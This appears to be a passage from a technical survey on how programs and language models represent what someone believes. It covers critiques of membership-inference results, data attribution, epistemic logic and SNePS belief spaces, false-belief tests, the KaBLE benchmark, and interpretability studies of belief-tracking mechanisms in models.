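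None of the controls that Yu and colleagues ran rules out this possibility. They matched passages by topic, but the matched passages still came from the two periods. They shuffled the labels and the AUC fell to chance, which shows that the classifier wasn't fitting noise. But shuffling breaks the labels' link with dates as well as with exposure, so the result doesn't show which of the two the classifier relied on. They also varied the wording of the prompt, but that didn't change the passages.

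The labels are doubtful for at least one model. The prompt that van Dort and Heuss used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, almost six years after the start of the supposedly unseen period, so some or all of the "unseen" passages may have been in its training data. If the model had seen both groups, the classifier's AUC of 0.71 on this model must reflect something other than whether the text was seen, possibly its age.

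The signal disappeared on another benchmark, MIMIR. The three models that Yu and colleagues tested on it scored between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of documents coming from different collections, which they say made differences in exposure impossible to detect. But a difference between collections should have made the groups easier to separate, since the classifier could have learned to recognise the collection. The standard version of MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues released in 2024, takes both groups from one collection, the Pile. It uses the Pile's training portion as the seen text and its test portion as the unseen text, so the groups have no systematic difference in date. If Yu and colleagues used that version, the signal disappeared when the date difference was removed, as the date explanation predicts.

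The collapse is not decisive, because these models may have seen both portions of the Pile or neither, leaving no difference in exposure to detect. Yu and colleagues also got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on excerpts from books inside and outside a known training collection, but they did not match the books by publication date, so the same doubt applies.

The experiments don't rule out the possibility that the dates account for the main result. Researchers could test this directly by taking a model with public training data and applying the method to passages from 2017 and 2018 that the model had never seen. If the classifier separated the two years about as well as before, the dates would be enough to explain the signal. If it failed on these passages but could separate seen from unseen passages from the same month, the signal would be due to exposure.

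### Tracing an answer to the training data

Even a reliable test for memory would not identify the training texts the memory came from. The three main ways to look for those texts each establish something different.

Text matching searches the training data for passages that share wording with the answer. A long, unusual match is good evidence that the model memorised the passage or a copy of it. For a common sentence, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", a search may return thousands of documents that agree with the answer, with no indication of which ones contributed to it. If the search finds no match, the model may still have learned the fact from a differently worded text rather than inferred it. The method also needs access to the training data, which most companies don't publish.

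Influence estimates ask how the answer would change if training had given one document slightly more or less weight. A standard approximation for a document z and an answer q is

influence(z, q) ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the document more probable, and g(q) is the same for the answer. The matrix H describes how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. If the two directions agree after correcting for H, giving the document more weight in training makes the answer more probable.

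This influence estimate comes closer to measuring contribution than word matching does, because it concerns the effect of training on the document. A document can have a large influence without stating the fact, for instance by teaching the model how to answer questions about capitals. The estimate is approximate because it describes the effect of a small change in the document's weight in training, and because H has to be simplified for a large model. Retraining without the document is a more direct check, but it usually takes far too much computation. It can also miss a contribution, since if two documents teach the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged.

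Developers can also train a model to name its sources. They attach an identifier to each training document, train the model on the text and identifiers together, and then teach it to give the identifier with its answer. If they plant an invented fact in exactly one document and the model later names that document, it has kept a link between the fact and its origin. When a fact appears in many documents, a correct identifier shows only that the model can name one that contains it. The training rewards naming any of those documents, so it may teach the model to find corroboration. Similarly, rewarding correct answers failed to improve the citations in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment. Developers could test whether the named document taught the model the fact by training another copy without that document. But if the copy still gave the same answer, the original might have learned the fact from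 either the named document or another one.

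## Reporting a belief without holding it

A program that helps the traveller may have to say both what Anna thinks about the bridge and whether it is closed. If the program stores her remark as "the bridge is closed", it adopts her claim. If it discards the remark because the map shows an open bridge, it can't explain why she is walking towards the ferry. It has to store "Anna believes the bridge is closed", and its inference rules must not let it infer from this that the bridge is closed.

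### Belief as an operator

Logicians treat "Anna believes that" as an operator, a symbol that turns one statement into another. If p stands for "the bridge is closed", then B(Anna, p) stands for "Anna believes that the bridge is closed". This approach, epistemic logic, goes back to Jaakko Hintikka in the 1960s. It has no rule for inferring p from B(Anna, p), so a program can store both B(Anna, p) and not-p without contradiction.

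The usual definition of such operators relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. In the lecture slides *AI Fundamentals*, Simi (2017) explains that an agent knows a statement exactly when it is true in every world the agent considers possible. The definition of belief has the same form. Suppose the bridge is open, but Anna considers only two worlds possible, and the bridge is closed in both. The ferry runs in only one. Then she believes that the bridge is closed and has no belief about whether the ferry runs.

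The real world, where the bridge is open, is not one of the two worlds Anna considers possible. Logicians allow this for belief, but for knowledge they require the real world to be among those a person considers possible, so whatever someone knows is true. Philosophers therefore call knowledge factive.

The definition makes Anna an implausibly good reasoner. Anything that follows logically from her beliefs is true in all her worlds, so she believes that too, along with every theorem of mathematics. The definition also leaves out why she believes what she does, so a program that has to explain or retract her beliefs needs a separate record of her reasons.

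### Belief spaces

Martins and Shapiro's *A Model for Belief Revision* (1988) combined the two kinds of record. Their program attaches to each derived proposition the set of starting assumptions used to derive it, much like one of de Kleer's environments. De Kleer's module relies on the solver to supply these dependencies, whereas this program works them out from the inference rule it has just applied. A chosen set of starting assumptions determines a belief space, which contains those assumptions and everything the program has derived from them alone. The program searches only the current belief space.

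Martins and Shapiro's *Reasoning in Multiple Belief Spaces* describes a program that keeps different people's views in one database. In its example, a university uses the program to schedule meetings. Everyone assumes that no meeting is both in the morning and in the afternoon, and that two meetings can't fill the same slot. Stu teaches a seminar in the morning, so from his assumptions the program concludes that the faculty meeting should be in the afternoon. Tony's assumptions include an afternoon tennis appointment, so from his it concludes that the meeting should be in the morning. These contradictory conclusions can both stay in the database because no single belief space contains both.

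The conflict matters only when someone asks for a meeting that suits both Stu and Tony. The program then works from their combined assumptions, finds that they are inconsistent, and reports that at least one must be dropped. If only one of two contradictory conclusions is in the current space, the program records that the combination is inconsistent and continues.

In this system, a proposition counts as believed if it belongs to the current belief space. The program can therefore reason from Stu's assumptions and then from Tony's without holding any belief of its own about the meeting. In the traveller's case, the program should also be able to hold its own belief that Anna thinks the bridge is closed.

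### Building a proposition without asserting it

SNePS, the network language on which Martins and Shapiro built their program, can represent someone's belief without asserting that the belief is true. In a University at Buffalo tutorial, the user tells Cassie, an imaginary agent whose beliefs the network represents, that John believes Opus can fly. The network needs a node for "Opus can fly", because John's belief has to be about something. The user's command builds that node but asserts only the larger proposition that John believes Opus can fly. In the tutorial's terms, "Opus can fly" is in John's belief space, and "John believes that Opus can fly" is in Cassie's.

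The distinction is useful only if later searches preserve it. SNePS has one command that finds every proposition matching a pattern. Another, which Rapaport (2003) describes in *Finding Asserted Beliefs*, returns only the asserted ones. If a program used the first command to answer "Who can fly?", its results would include Opus, and it would report John's opinion as Cassie's.

Under an earlier SNePS rule, the program believed any proposition that was not part of another one. This rule handles "it is not the case that John hits Mary" correctly, because "John hits Mary" is part of the denial, so the program doesn't believe it. But SNePS gives each proposition only one node. If "the bridge is closed" is part of the report about Anna, the old rule would prevent the program from believing it too. In the version that Martins and Shapiro describe, whether the program believes a proposition depends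 on the assumptions that support it. The program can then represent Anna's belief whether or not it shares that belief.

### Why equivalent names are not interchangeable

If two names refer to the same thing, we can usually swap them without making a true sentence false, but this fails inside belief reports. In Rapaport and Shapiro's *Quasi-Indexical Reference in Propositional Semantic Networks*, John has just become the editor of the magazine *Byte* but doesn't know it. He has heard about the salary and believes that the editor of *Byte* is rich. He also believes that he himself is not rich, because he has lost heavily on the stock market. Since John is the editor, a program that swapped the names would wrongly conclude that John believes he himself is rich.

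In terms of possible worlds, the swap goes wrong because John and the editor are the same person in the real world, but somebody else has the job in the worlds John considers possible. The equation "John = the editor" is one of the program's facts, but John's beliefs depend on the equations he accepts.

Rapaport and Shapiro's solution is to keep separate nodes for the people in John's beliefs and the people in the program's own beliefs. If the program believes that someone called Lucy is young, and John believes that someone called Lucy is rich, the network starts with two Lucy nodes. When the program learns that they are the same, it adds a link marking them as the same person. To infer that John believes he himself is rich, the program needs two premises from inside John's belief space: that John believes the editor is rich, and that John believes he himself is the editor.

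The phrase "he himself" stands for a thought that John would express with "I". Replacing it with "John" is no safer than replacing it with "the editor", because John might not know his own name if he had amnesia. The network therefore has a dedicated node for John's concept of himself, which the program would express as "he".

Ordinary speakers are less strict. Rapaport and Shapiro observe that most people who heard that the editor is John, and that John thinks the editor is rich, would conclude that John thinks himself rich. But suppose John believes that all identical twins are conceited and doesn't know that he is an identical twin. Hardly anyone would conclude that John thinks himself conceited. In the first case, listeners reasonably guess that John knows what job he has, so they attribute to him the belief that he is the editor.

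### Assuming that other people agree

We attribute most beliefs to other people by assuming they share ours. Anna has never mentioned that the ferry floats, but the traveller assumes she thinks so. *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification* (Ballim, Wilks and Barnden, 1991) describes ViewGen, a program that attributes beliefs in the same way. It stores its own beliefs as groups of propositions about particular topics. For other people, it stores mainly the beliefs that differ from its own, in a nested group called a viewpoint. If John thinks the Earth is flat, ViewGen stores that in John's viewpoint, but it doesn't record that he also thinks the Earth has oceans.

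When the program needs the rest of someone's view, it constructs it by assuming that the person shares its own beliefs, unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary. In one example, the program acts as a medical diagnostician and holds the beliefs that John is six feet tall and not healthy. It has also recorded that John considers himself healthy. To work out how John sees himself, it tries to copy both of its own beliefs into John's viewpoint. It succeeds with the belief about his height, but the contrary belief already there blocks "not healthy."

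The same procedure works at any depth, so ViewGen runs it on demand. Ballim and colleagues ask readers whether they already know what Mr Gorbachev believes the US President believes about Colonel Qaddafi. Readers can work out an answer, but they are unlikely to have one stored. Lee and Wilks report in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* that Lee studied recorded dialogues and found no exchange that required more than two levels of nesting.

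Ballim and colleagues considered nested groups essential and criticised SNePS for having no natural equivalent. An assertion flag is enough just to avoid confusing John's opinion with Cassie's. Nested groups help when the program has to reason as John would, because they separate the beliefs it should use from those it shouldn't.

The program shouldn't assume by default that other people share every kind of information it has. A diagnosis is not common knowledge, so Lee and Wilks add a rule for stereotypes, under which the program ascribes medical beliefs to John if it believes he is a doctor. They don't apply the general default to goals and intentions, since Anna's wish to reach the other bank is no evidence that anyone else wants to. The default is weakest when the program has learned something the other person had no chance to learn. If the bridge reopens while Anna is asleep, the program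 will assume she knows unless it treats her being asleep as evidence that she doesn't.

### Trust as a separate step

Copying in the opposite direction, from Anna's viewpoint into the program's own beliefs, needs a different rule. Suppose Anna tells the program that the bridge is closed. In Lee and Wilks's account, a speaker who informs someone of something believes it and wants the hearer to believe it, so the program ascribes that belief and that goal to Anna. At this point it has learned only about her. To adopt the claim, it has to perform a further operation, called accept-belief, which has three conditions:

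- The program believes that Anna believes that the bridge is closed.
- The program does not believe that the bridge is open.
- The program believes that Anna is trustworthy.

If the program has accepted the old map, the condition about the open bridge fails, and Anna's honesty makes no difference until the program drops the map. If the program has no belief about the bridge but its records show that Anna, though sincere, is often wrong about such things, the trust condition fails. In both cases the program can still report her belief and predict that she will head for the ferry.

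The asymmetry between the two directions is reasonable. If the program wrongly assumes that Anna shares a belief, it is mistaken about Anna, but if it adopts a false belief of hers, it is mistaken about the bridge and everything else it infers from that belief.

Without a rule like this, a believer can adopt someone else's beliefs without noticing. In *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, Wilks and Bien (1983) proposed that when a believer works out what someone else believes, some of the results sometimes end up among the believer's own beliefs. They called this side effect percolation and suggested that it could explain how people acquire beliefs for which they have no support.

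The accept-belief rule's trust condition covers Anna on every subject, although she may be reliable about bridges but not about medicine. The rule also adds the claim to the program's beliefs without recording that this depended on trusting her. A truth maintenance system can record the dependence by storing a justification whose in-list contains Anna's remark and her trustworthiness. If the program later drops its belief that she is trustworthy, it can withdraw the claim and keep the report that she made it.

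### Stories in which a character is wrong

Language models are not designed with an assertion flag or an accept-belief operation. The words "the bridge is closed" look the same in a model's context whether or not "Anna believes that" comes before them. Researchers therefore have to judge from the model's answers whether it distinguishes the report from the claim, or look in its activations for a mechanism that does this.

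The oldest behavioural test comes from child psychology. In a false-belief story, a character lacks information that the reader has. Sam, for example, finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. A reader who assumed Sam shared their own belief would expect her to think the bag contains popcorn, so the correct answer, chocolate, seems to require keeping track of what Sam knows.

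In February 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models solved most stories of this type. Later that month, Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories that should have reversed the answer, such as making the bag transparent, making Sam unable to read, or having her fill the bag with popcorn herself. The model still tended to answer that Sam thought the bag contained chocolate. It may have learned from the many published versions of the story that the character is mistaken and that the answer is whatever is on the label.

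The model attributed a false belief to Sam that she had no reason to hold. ViewGen's default can cause the opposite error, attributing too much knowledge to her when she has been left out of something. A test in which every character is mistaken can't detect the model's error, because a model that always picks the false belief will get full marks.

Later studies added stories to catch it. Kosinski's revised study, published in 2024, gave 11 models 40 tasks of eight stories each. One was a false-belief story, three were close variants in which the character's belief was true, and four were the same stories with the contents or locations reversed. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task. Even with a one-in-two chance on each story, guessing would succeed only once in 256 attempts. The older and smaller models passed no tasks. Two models from late 2022 and early 2023 passed 20%, and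 the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of six-year-old children.

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Franken and colleagues addressed the problem of familiar stories by having a language model fill in a template to produce thousands of new ones. The template let them change a single element, such as whether the character sees an event, and leave the rest alone. Human raters checked that the stories were easy to understand and the correct answers unambiguous. GPT-4's answers followed a pattern similar to people's but were less reliable, and the other models had difficulty.

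*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) found a similar flaw in a test about faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing the relevant facts. The model is asked whether the speaker knew, and the right answer is always no. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, scored perfectly. The researchers suspected that it might simply favour answering that the speaker didn't know, so they wrote three versions of each new story, one suggesting that the speaker knew, one suggesting that the speaker didn't, and one neutral. LLaMA2 did not properly distinguish between the versions, so its perfect score was little evidence that it understood the stories.

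GPT-4 did badly when asked whether the speaker knew, but answered perfectly when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. The researchers concluded that it made the right inference but tended to avoid committing to it. Test scores can therefore understate a model's ability, as well as overstate it when the model uses a shortcut.

Performance also improves with scale within a single type of test, as in the experiments by Steele and colleagues, where only the larger models could work out what a character believed. The models in the 2023 and 2024 studies are several generations old, so their failures are better evidence about how to design a test than about what current models can do.

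### The KaBLE benchmark

In all these stories the model has to infer what the character believes. KaBLE, a benchmark by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, removes that difficulty by stating the belief outright and then asking about it. It starts from 1,000 short statements on subjects such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true, and the other half are altered versions that are false. The researchers put each statement into 13 types of question, which makes 13,000 questions altogether. These four patterns show the contrast that matters most here:

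| What the model reads | What it has to answer | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Is the statement true? | Yes | No |
| "I believe that…" | Is the statement true? | Yes | No |
| "I believe that…" | Do I believe it? | Yes | Yes |
| "Mary believes that…" | Does Mary believe it? | Yes | Yes |

Other questions replace "believe" with "know", or build chains in which James knows that Mary knows something. These test whether models treat knowledge as factive, meaning that only true things can be known, and most did not do so consistently. People say "I know" about things that turn out to be false, so a model should treat a user's "I know" as direct evidence only that the user claims to know.

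Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release for the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives average results for 24 models, divided into newer models, starting with GPT-4o in May 2024, and older ones. On plain fact-checking, the newer models correctly judged 91.1% of the true statements and 91.5% of the false ones, compared with 84.8% and 71.5% for the older models.

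The models were much less accurate at confirming that the user held a belief when the belief was false than when it was true. Accuracy fell by 34.3 points for newer models and 38.6 points for older ones, but by only 1.6 and 15.5 points when the believer was Mary. According to the paper's abstract, newer models correctly confirmed 62.6% of users' false beliefs and 95% of other people's, while older models confirmed 52.5% and 79%, respectively. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on users' true beliefs to 64.4% on their false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

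#### Answering a different question

High accuracy on true beliefs is weak evidence that a model represents what the user believes, because "Is it true?" and "Do I believe it?" have the same answer whenever the statement is true, as the table shows. A model that ignored the words "I believe" and checked the fact would do well on true beliefs and fail on most false ones, which is close to how DeepSeek R1 performed.

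We can estimate how often this substitution would have to happen to explain the averages. Suppose a model answers the factual question in place of the belief question in a share m of cases and otherwise answers correctly. Let t and f be its accuracy when checking true and false statements. Then

accuracy on true beliefs = 1 − m(1 − t)

accuracy on false beliefs = 1 − mf

The gap between them is m(t + f − 1). For the newer models, t + f − 1 is 0.826, so a gap of 0.343 gives an m of about 0.42. From this we can predict the accuracy on false beliefs and compare it with the reported figure:

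| Models and believer | Gap (points) | Implied substitution | Predicted accuracy on false beliefs | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, the user | 34.3 | 42% | 62% | 62.6% |
| Older, the user | 38.6 | 69% | 51% | 52.5% |
| Newer, Mary or James | 1.6 | 2% | 98% | 95% |
| Older, Mary or James | 15.5 | 28% | 80% | 79% |

The predictions are close for a calculation that treats each group of models as a single model. They suggest that most of the failures came from answering the wrong question. In the same calculation, substitution almost disappeared in the newer models when the believer was a third person, but it still happened in about two out of five cases when the believer was the user.

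#### Inability or a habit of correcting

These failures may occur because the models can't represent a user's false belief, or because training has made them tend to correct a false belief even when they can represent it. The estimate of substitution is consistent with both explanations, since it doesn't show why a model would answer the wrong question.

The results for Mary are strong evidence against a general inability in the newer models. "Mary believes that…" and "I believe that…" have the same structure and were tested with the same false statements. A model that can confirm Mary's false belief 95% of the time can report a false claim without accepting it. The evidence is less clear for the older models, which also made many mistakes about Mary.

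Models could still have a more specific difficulty with the word "I". A listener has to convert a speaker's "I" into a concept of that speaker, a step that Rapaport and Shapiro's network makes explicit. A model that took "Do I believe it?" as a question about itself would say yes to true statements and no to false ones, which is the observed pattern. But chat models routinely turn a user's "I" into "you" in other conversations, so it would be odd if they failed to do so here in two cases out of five.

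The habit of correcting explains the difference between Mary and the user more directly. Developers train chat models to be accurate and to point out users' mistakes, and Mary isn't there to be corrected. According to Nature Asia, the researchers noted that models corrected the user's facts when they should have acknowledged the belief. The question itself may encourage this, because when someone says "I believe that…" and immediately asks "Do I believe it?", a helpful listener might guess that they want to know whether they are right, rather than to hear their own words repeated.

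For the newer models, then, a habit of correcting is the more likely explanation, although the published comparisons can't confirm it because they don't vary how a model was trained. Researchers could test it by giving the same questions to a model before and after its chat training. They could also ask the model for two separate answers, one about what the user believes and one about whether the belief is true. If a habit of correcting caused the failures, the model should then be better at acknowledging the belief, because it can make the correction in the other answer. If the word "I" caused them, replacing it with the user's name should help even when the model gives only one answer.

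The study appeared in November 2025, so it covers none of the models released in the year since. The distinction it tests still matters in practice, and the press release gives the example of mental health care, where a doctor often has to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat the patient. A model that answers "No, that is not true" correctly rejects the belief but omits the fact that the patient holds it.

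## How language models tie a belief to the person who holds it

A model that correctly reports what Mary falsely believes has separated her belief from the fact, but its answer doesn't show how. Researchers therefore search the model's activations for an equivalent of SNePS's assertion flag.

### What would show a separate representation

Suppose a text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, that Ben believes it is green, and that it is really red. If a model represents Anna's belief separately, researchers should be able to show four things:

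1. A probe can read "blue" from the activations as Anna's colour, as distinct from Ben's colour and the real one.
2. Changing what the probe reads changes the answer about Anna, but not the answers about Ben or about the cup itself.
3. The same part of the activations does this job when the wording changes, for example when Anna "reckons" or "is convinced" that the cup is blue.
4. The model relies on this part in ordinary runs, so deleting it spoils the answers about Anna.

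Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, an intervention may produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally take. A mechanism that works for only one sentence pattern may have little to do with belief. The texts also have to rule out shortcuts, such as always choosing the false answer.

### Probing and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, provided early evidence on the first two points. They used stories from BigToM, a collection that Gandhi and colleagues generated from a template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and saved Mistral-7B's activations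 at the last token.

They trained two probes on each of the model's attention heads, the parallel units in a layer that move information between tokens. One probe predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On Noor's belief, most did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. A head that tracked only the truth couldn't have supported that accuracy, because Noor's belief is true in one version of the story and false in the other.

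To find out whether this information affected the answers, the researchers pushed the activations of the most informative heads along directions taken from the probes. They then asked the model what the character believed:

| Model and direction of the push | Right when the character sees the change | Right when the character misses it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
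| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, "the character believes it and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column is the most informative, because a push that merely made the model favour false beliefs would improve its answers on one version of each story and worsen them on the other. That is roughly what happened in DeepSeek. Mistral improved on both versions together, so the push did more than shift a bias. But the direction for the character's belief alone had no useful effect in Mistral, even though a probe could read that belief. When the researchers applied the successful direction from questions about beliefs to questions about what the character would do next, the share of stories Mistral got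 right in both versions rose only from 26% to 33%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, found similar heads in models that process video as well as text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work by Bortoletto and colleagues found that such representations become more reliable as models get larger and when they are trained to follow instructions. The survey also takes the results of Zhu and colleagues as evidence that a model can distinguish the character's belief from its own. The labels don't support that conclusion, because the label for the second perspective was what had happened in the story, not what the model believed.

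### How a lookback finds what Bob believes

These results show that a model's activations contain a character's belief, but not how the model connects the belief to that character. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how it does this in a very simple kind of story. For example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, because the prompt tells it to use that answer when a character has no information. The researchers mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of such questions correctly.

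The model processes the story before the question, so it can't select the relevant fact in advance. Instead it marks the important words with ordering identifiers, which are patterns in the activations that record whether a word is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first content. Carla, the cup and coffee are the second of each kind.

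The model later uses these identifiers in what the researchers call a lookback. It makes two copies of an identifier. One copy, the address, sits at a word the model may need to find again, alongside a piece of information called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, moves to the place where the model needs the payload. The model retrieves the payload by matching the pointer to the address, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the two halves of a numbered ticket.

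Attention does the matching. The weight that a token t gives to an earlier token s is proportional to

exp(q · k / √d)

where the model computes the list of numbers q from the activations at t and the list k from those at s, and d is the length of each list. If t holds a pointer and s holds the matching address, q · k is large, so attention copies information from s to t.

For the question of what Bob believes the bottle contains, the process in Llama-3-70B is roughly as follows:

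1. In layers 20 to 34, the words for Bob and the bottle carry their ordering identifiers.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the word "beer" carries copies of both identifiers as an address. Its payload is its own identifier, "first content".
3. The question names Bob and the bottle, so copies of their identifiers reach the last token as pointers, by about layer 34.
4. In the *binding lookback*, these pointers match the address at "beer", and attention brings "first content" to the last token, where it stays until about layer 52.
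5. In the *answer lookback*, "first content" becomes a pointer itself. It leads back to "beer", and between layers 52 and 56 attention fetches the word.

A question that pairs Bob with the cup matches neither drink, which fits the answer "unknown".

#### Testing the steps

The best evidence for this account is an intervention that produces an answer neither story would give by itself. In the original story, the first content mentioned is beer, and Carla fills her cup with coffee, so the correct answer to what she believes it contains is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. After layer 56, this made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so by then the activations carried the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", the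 first content in the original story, so the activations there carried a position in the list of contents rather than a particular drink.

In another test, the researchers changed the addresses but not the words. They reversed the order of the two sentences, so that "coffee" came first and "beer" second, then copied the activations at each drink to the same word in the original run. The model now answered with the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Swapping the identifiers at the characters and objects changed the answer only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, as the account predicts.

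A third lookback handles what the characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Copying the activations at the sentence about visibility from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't changes the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations at the question works only after layer 31, while copying both sets works from layer 10 onwards. The gap between layers 23 and 31 would be explained if the model matches a pointer at the question with an address at the visibility sentence in those layers, because changing only one would leave a mismatch. The researchers suspect that the payload identifies the character Bob can see, but they couldn't confirm this with two characters.

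This account does much better than a probe on the second of the four tests, since it predicts specific wrong answers in advance. Its record on the third is mixed. Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. They also found signs of the steps in similar layers on the BigToM stories, but the information lay along quite different directions in the activations. The model seems to repeat the procedure without reusing the same parts. With three characters, the Qwen model still followed the steps when nobody could see anyone else, but none of the three models could reliably answer the questions when some characters could see others.

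The Bob and Carla stories also contain no false beliefs, since each character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The lookback explains how a model finds what Bob believes, but if Bob were wrong, the model would also have to keep his belief separate from what the container actually holds.

### A shared slot and a router

Steele and colleagues studied this problem with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each text ended with an unfinished sentence, either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is", and the model supplied the colour. The order of the first two sentences varied at random, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. Models without chat training needed a few worked examples before they could complete both endings correctly.

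The slice of activations that the researchers copied from one run to another is a subspace, a small set of directions. If P is the matrix that keeps only the part of the activations inside the subspace, and h(donor) comes from the run that supplies the slice, the intervention is

h′ = P h(donor) + (I − P) h

The researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted P until the swap made the model give the donor's colour as reliably as possible.

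One such subspace, the value slot, holds the colour. When the researchers trained it using only questions about Anna's belief, it turned out to change the answers about reality almost as much, and the reverse was also true. The table gives this effect as a share of the slot's effect on the kind of question used to train it:

| Model | Slot's effect on the other kind of question | Largest effect of a router on the other kind of question |
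|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The slot stores a colour without marking it as Anna's belief or as true, since a slot reserved for her belief would not have affected the real colour. It is probably not just the model's preparation for saying a colour word, which would be the same for both questions, because the result also held at five layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, starting a quarter of the way through. That is probably too early for the answer to be ready, judging by how late the word appears in Llama-3-70B.

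The slot also records little about how Anna came by her belief. In another set of texts, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carla sees only one of them do it, so the model has to infer what Carla believes. Changing which painter Carla sees changed the answer in about 99% of cases, but adding a sentence about visibility hardly ever changed the answer when the text stated the belief outright. Yet the subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs overlap. In the models without chat training, each subspace controlled the other kind of belief at 0.74 to 0.97 of its own range. In the chat-trained Qwen model, the subspace for stated beliefs reached only 0.47 on inferred ones, so the overlap is incomplete.

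#### Selecting belief or reality

A second kind of subspace at the end of the question, the router, keeps the two colours apart. To separate the router from the colour itself, the researchers took donor activations from a text about a different object in a different colour, for example one in which someone believes that a bowl is green. They inserted a small part of these activations into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which the models normally complete with the real colour, red. The models would answer "green" if the inserted part carried a colour, or "blue", the cup's believed colour, if it carried an instruction to use the belief. They answered "blue" every time. Activations from a donor text about reality switched answers the other way, from the believed colour to the real one.

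Belief and reality have separate routers. In the table, the belief router has at most 0.16 times the reality router's effect on questions about reality, and the same maximum holds for the reality router's relative effect on questions about belief. In further runs on Qwen models, the ratio reached at most 0.28, below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set before testing the other model families.

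A subspace trained to change answers might do so through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. To check this, the researchers deleted the routers from ordinary runs with no donor text. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and deleting the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 60% to zero on belief questions and from 77% to 2% on reality questions. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had little effect. Deleting the routers also shifted the models' answers towards the competing colour, as one would expect if the deletion removed only the selection.

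The router therefore passes the fourth test in two models. Some evidence suggests it also passes the third, since a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model tested. Inserting the belief router into a question that already asked about a belief should have changed nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer in Qwen models. The researchers attribute this to slightly unnatural donor activations.

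All these texts are short and follow a few templates, and the interventions covered only models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. More importantly, a text with one believer can't show whether the router selects Anna's belief or just "the belief". Prakash and colleagues used two characters but no false beliefs, while Steele and colleagues used a false belief with only one possible holder. The example with Anna, Ben and the real colour would combine a false belief with a second character. If the router is specific to a holder, inserting Anna's router into a question about Ben should change the answer from green to blue.

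### Why a probe finds a tag that the slot lacks

Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the activations at the colour words. In the chat-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it distinguished the believed colour from the real one perfectly in layers 1 to 28. This seems to contradict the finding that the slot has no such tag.

The two results concern different parts of the same activations. We can write the activations at a colour word as

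h = value + frame + everything else

where "frame" is whatever shows that the word came from the sentence about belief or the sentence about reality. The probe can use all of h, so it finds the frame. The intervention replaces only the value, because the value is what determines which colour the model says. A perfect probe is not surprising here. The words "Anna believes" or "In reality" come before the colour, and attention can easily carry traces of them forward.

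The frame at the colour word may still have a function. To answer a question about Anna, the model has to retrieve "blue" and not "red", so something has to distinguish the two words. In a lookback, the frame could be the address and the router the pointer that matches it. Steele and colleagues consider it possible that the router is such a pointer, but they haven't tested whether attention uses it that way. One could test this by swapping only the frame parts of "blue" and "red". If they serve as addresses, the model should then say that Anna thinks the cup is red and that it is really blue.

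### Fiction, time and other departures from reality

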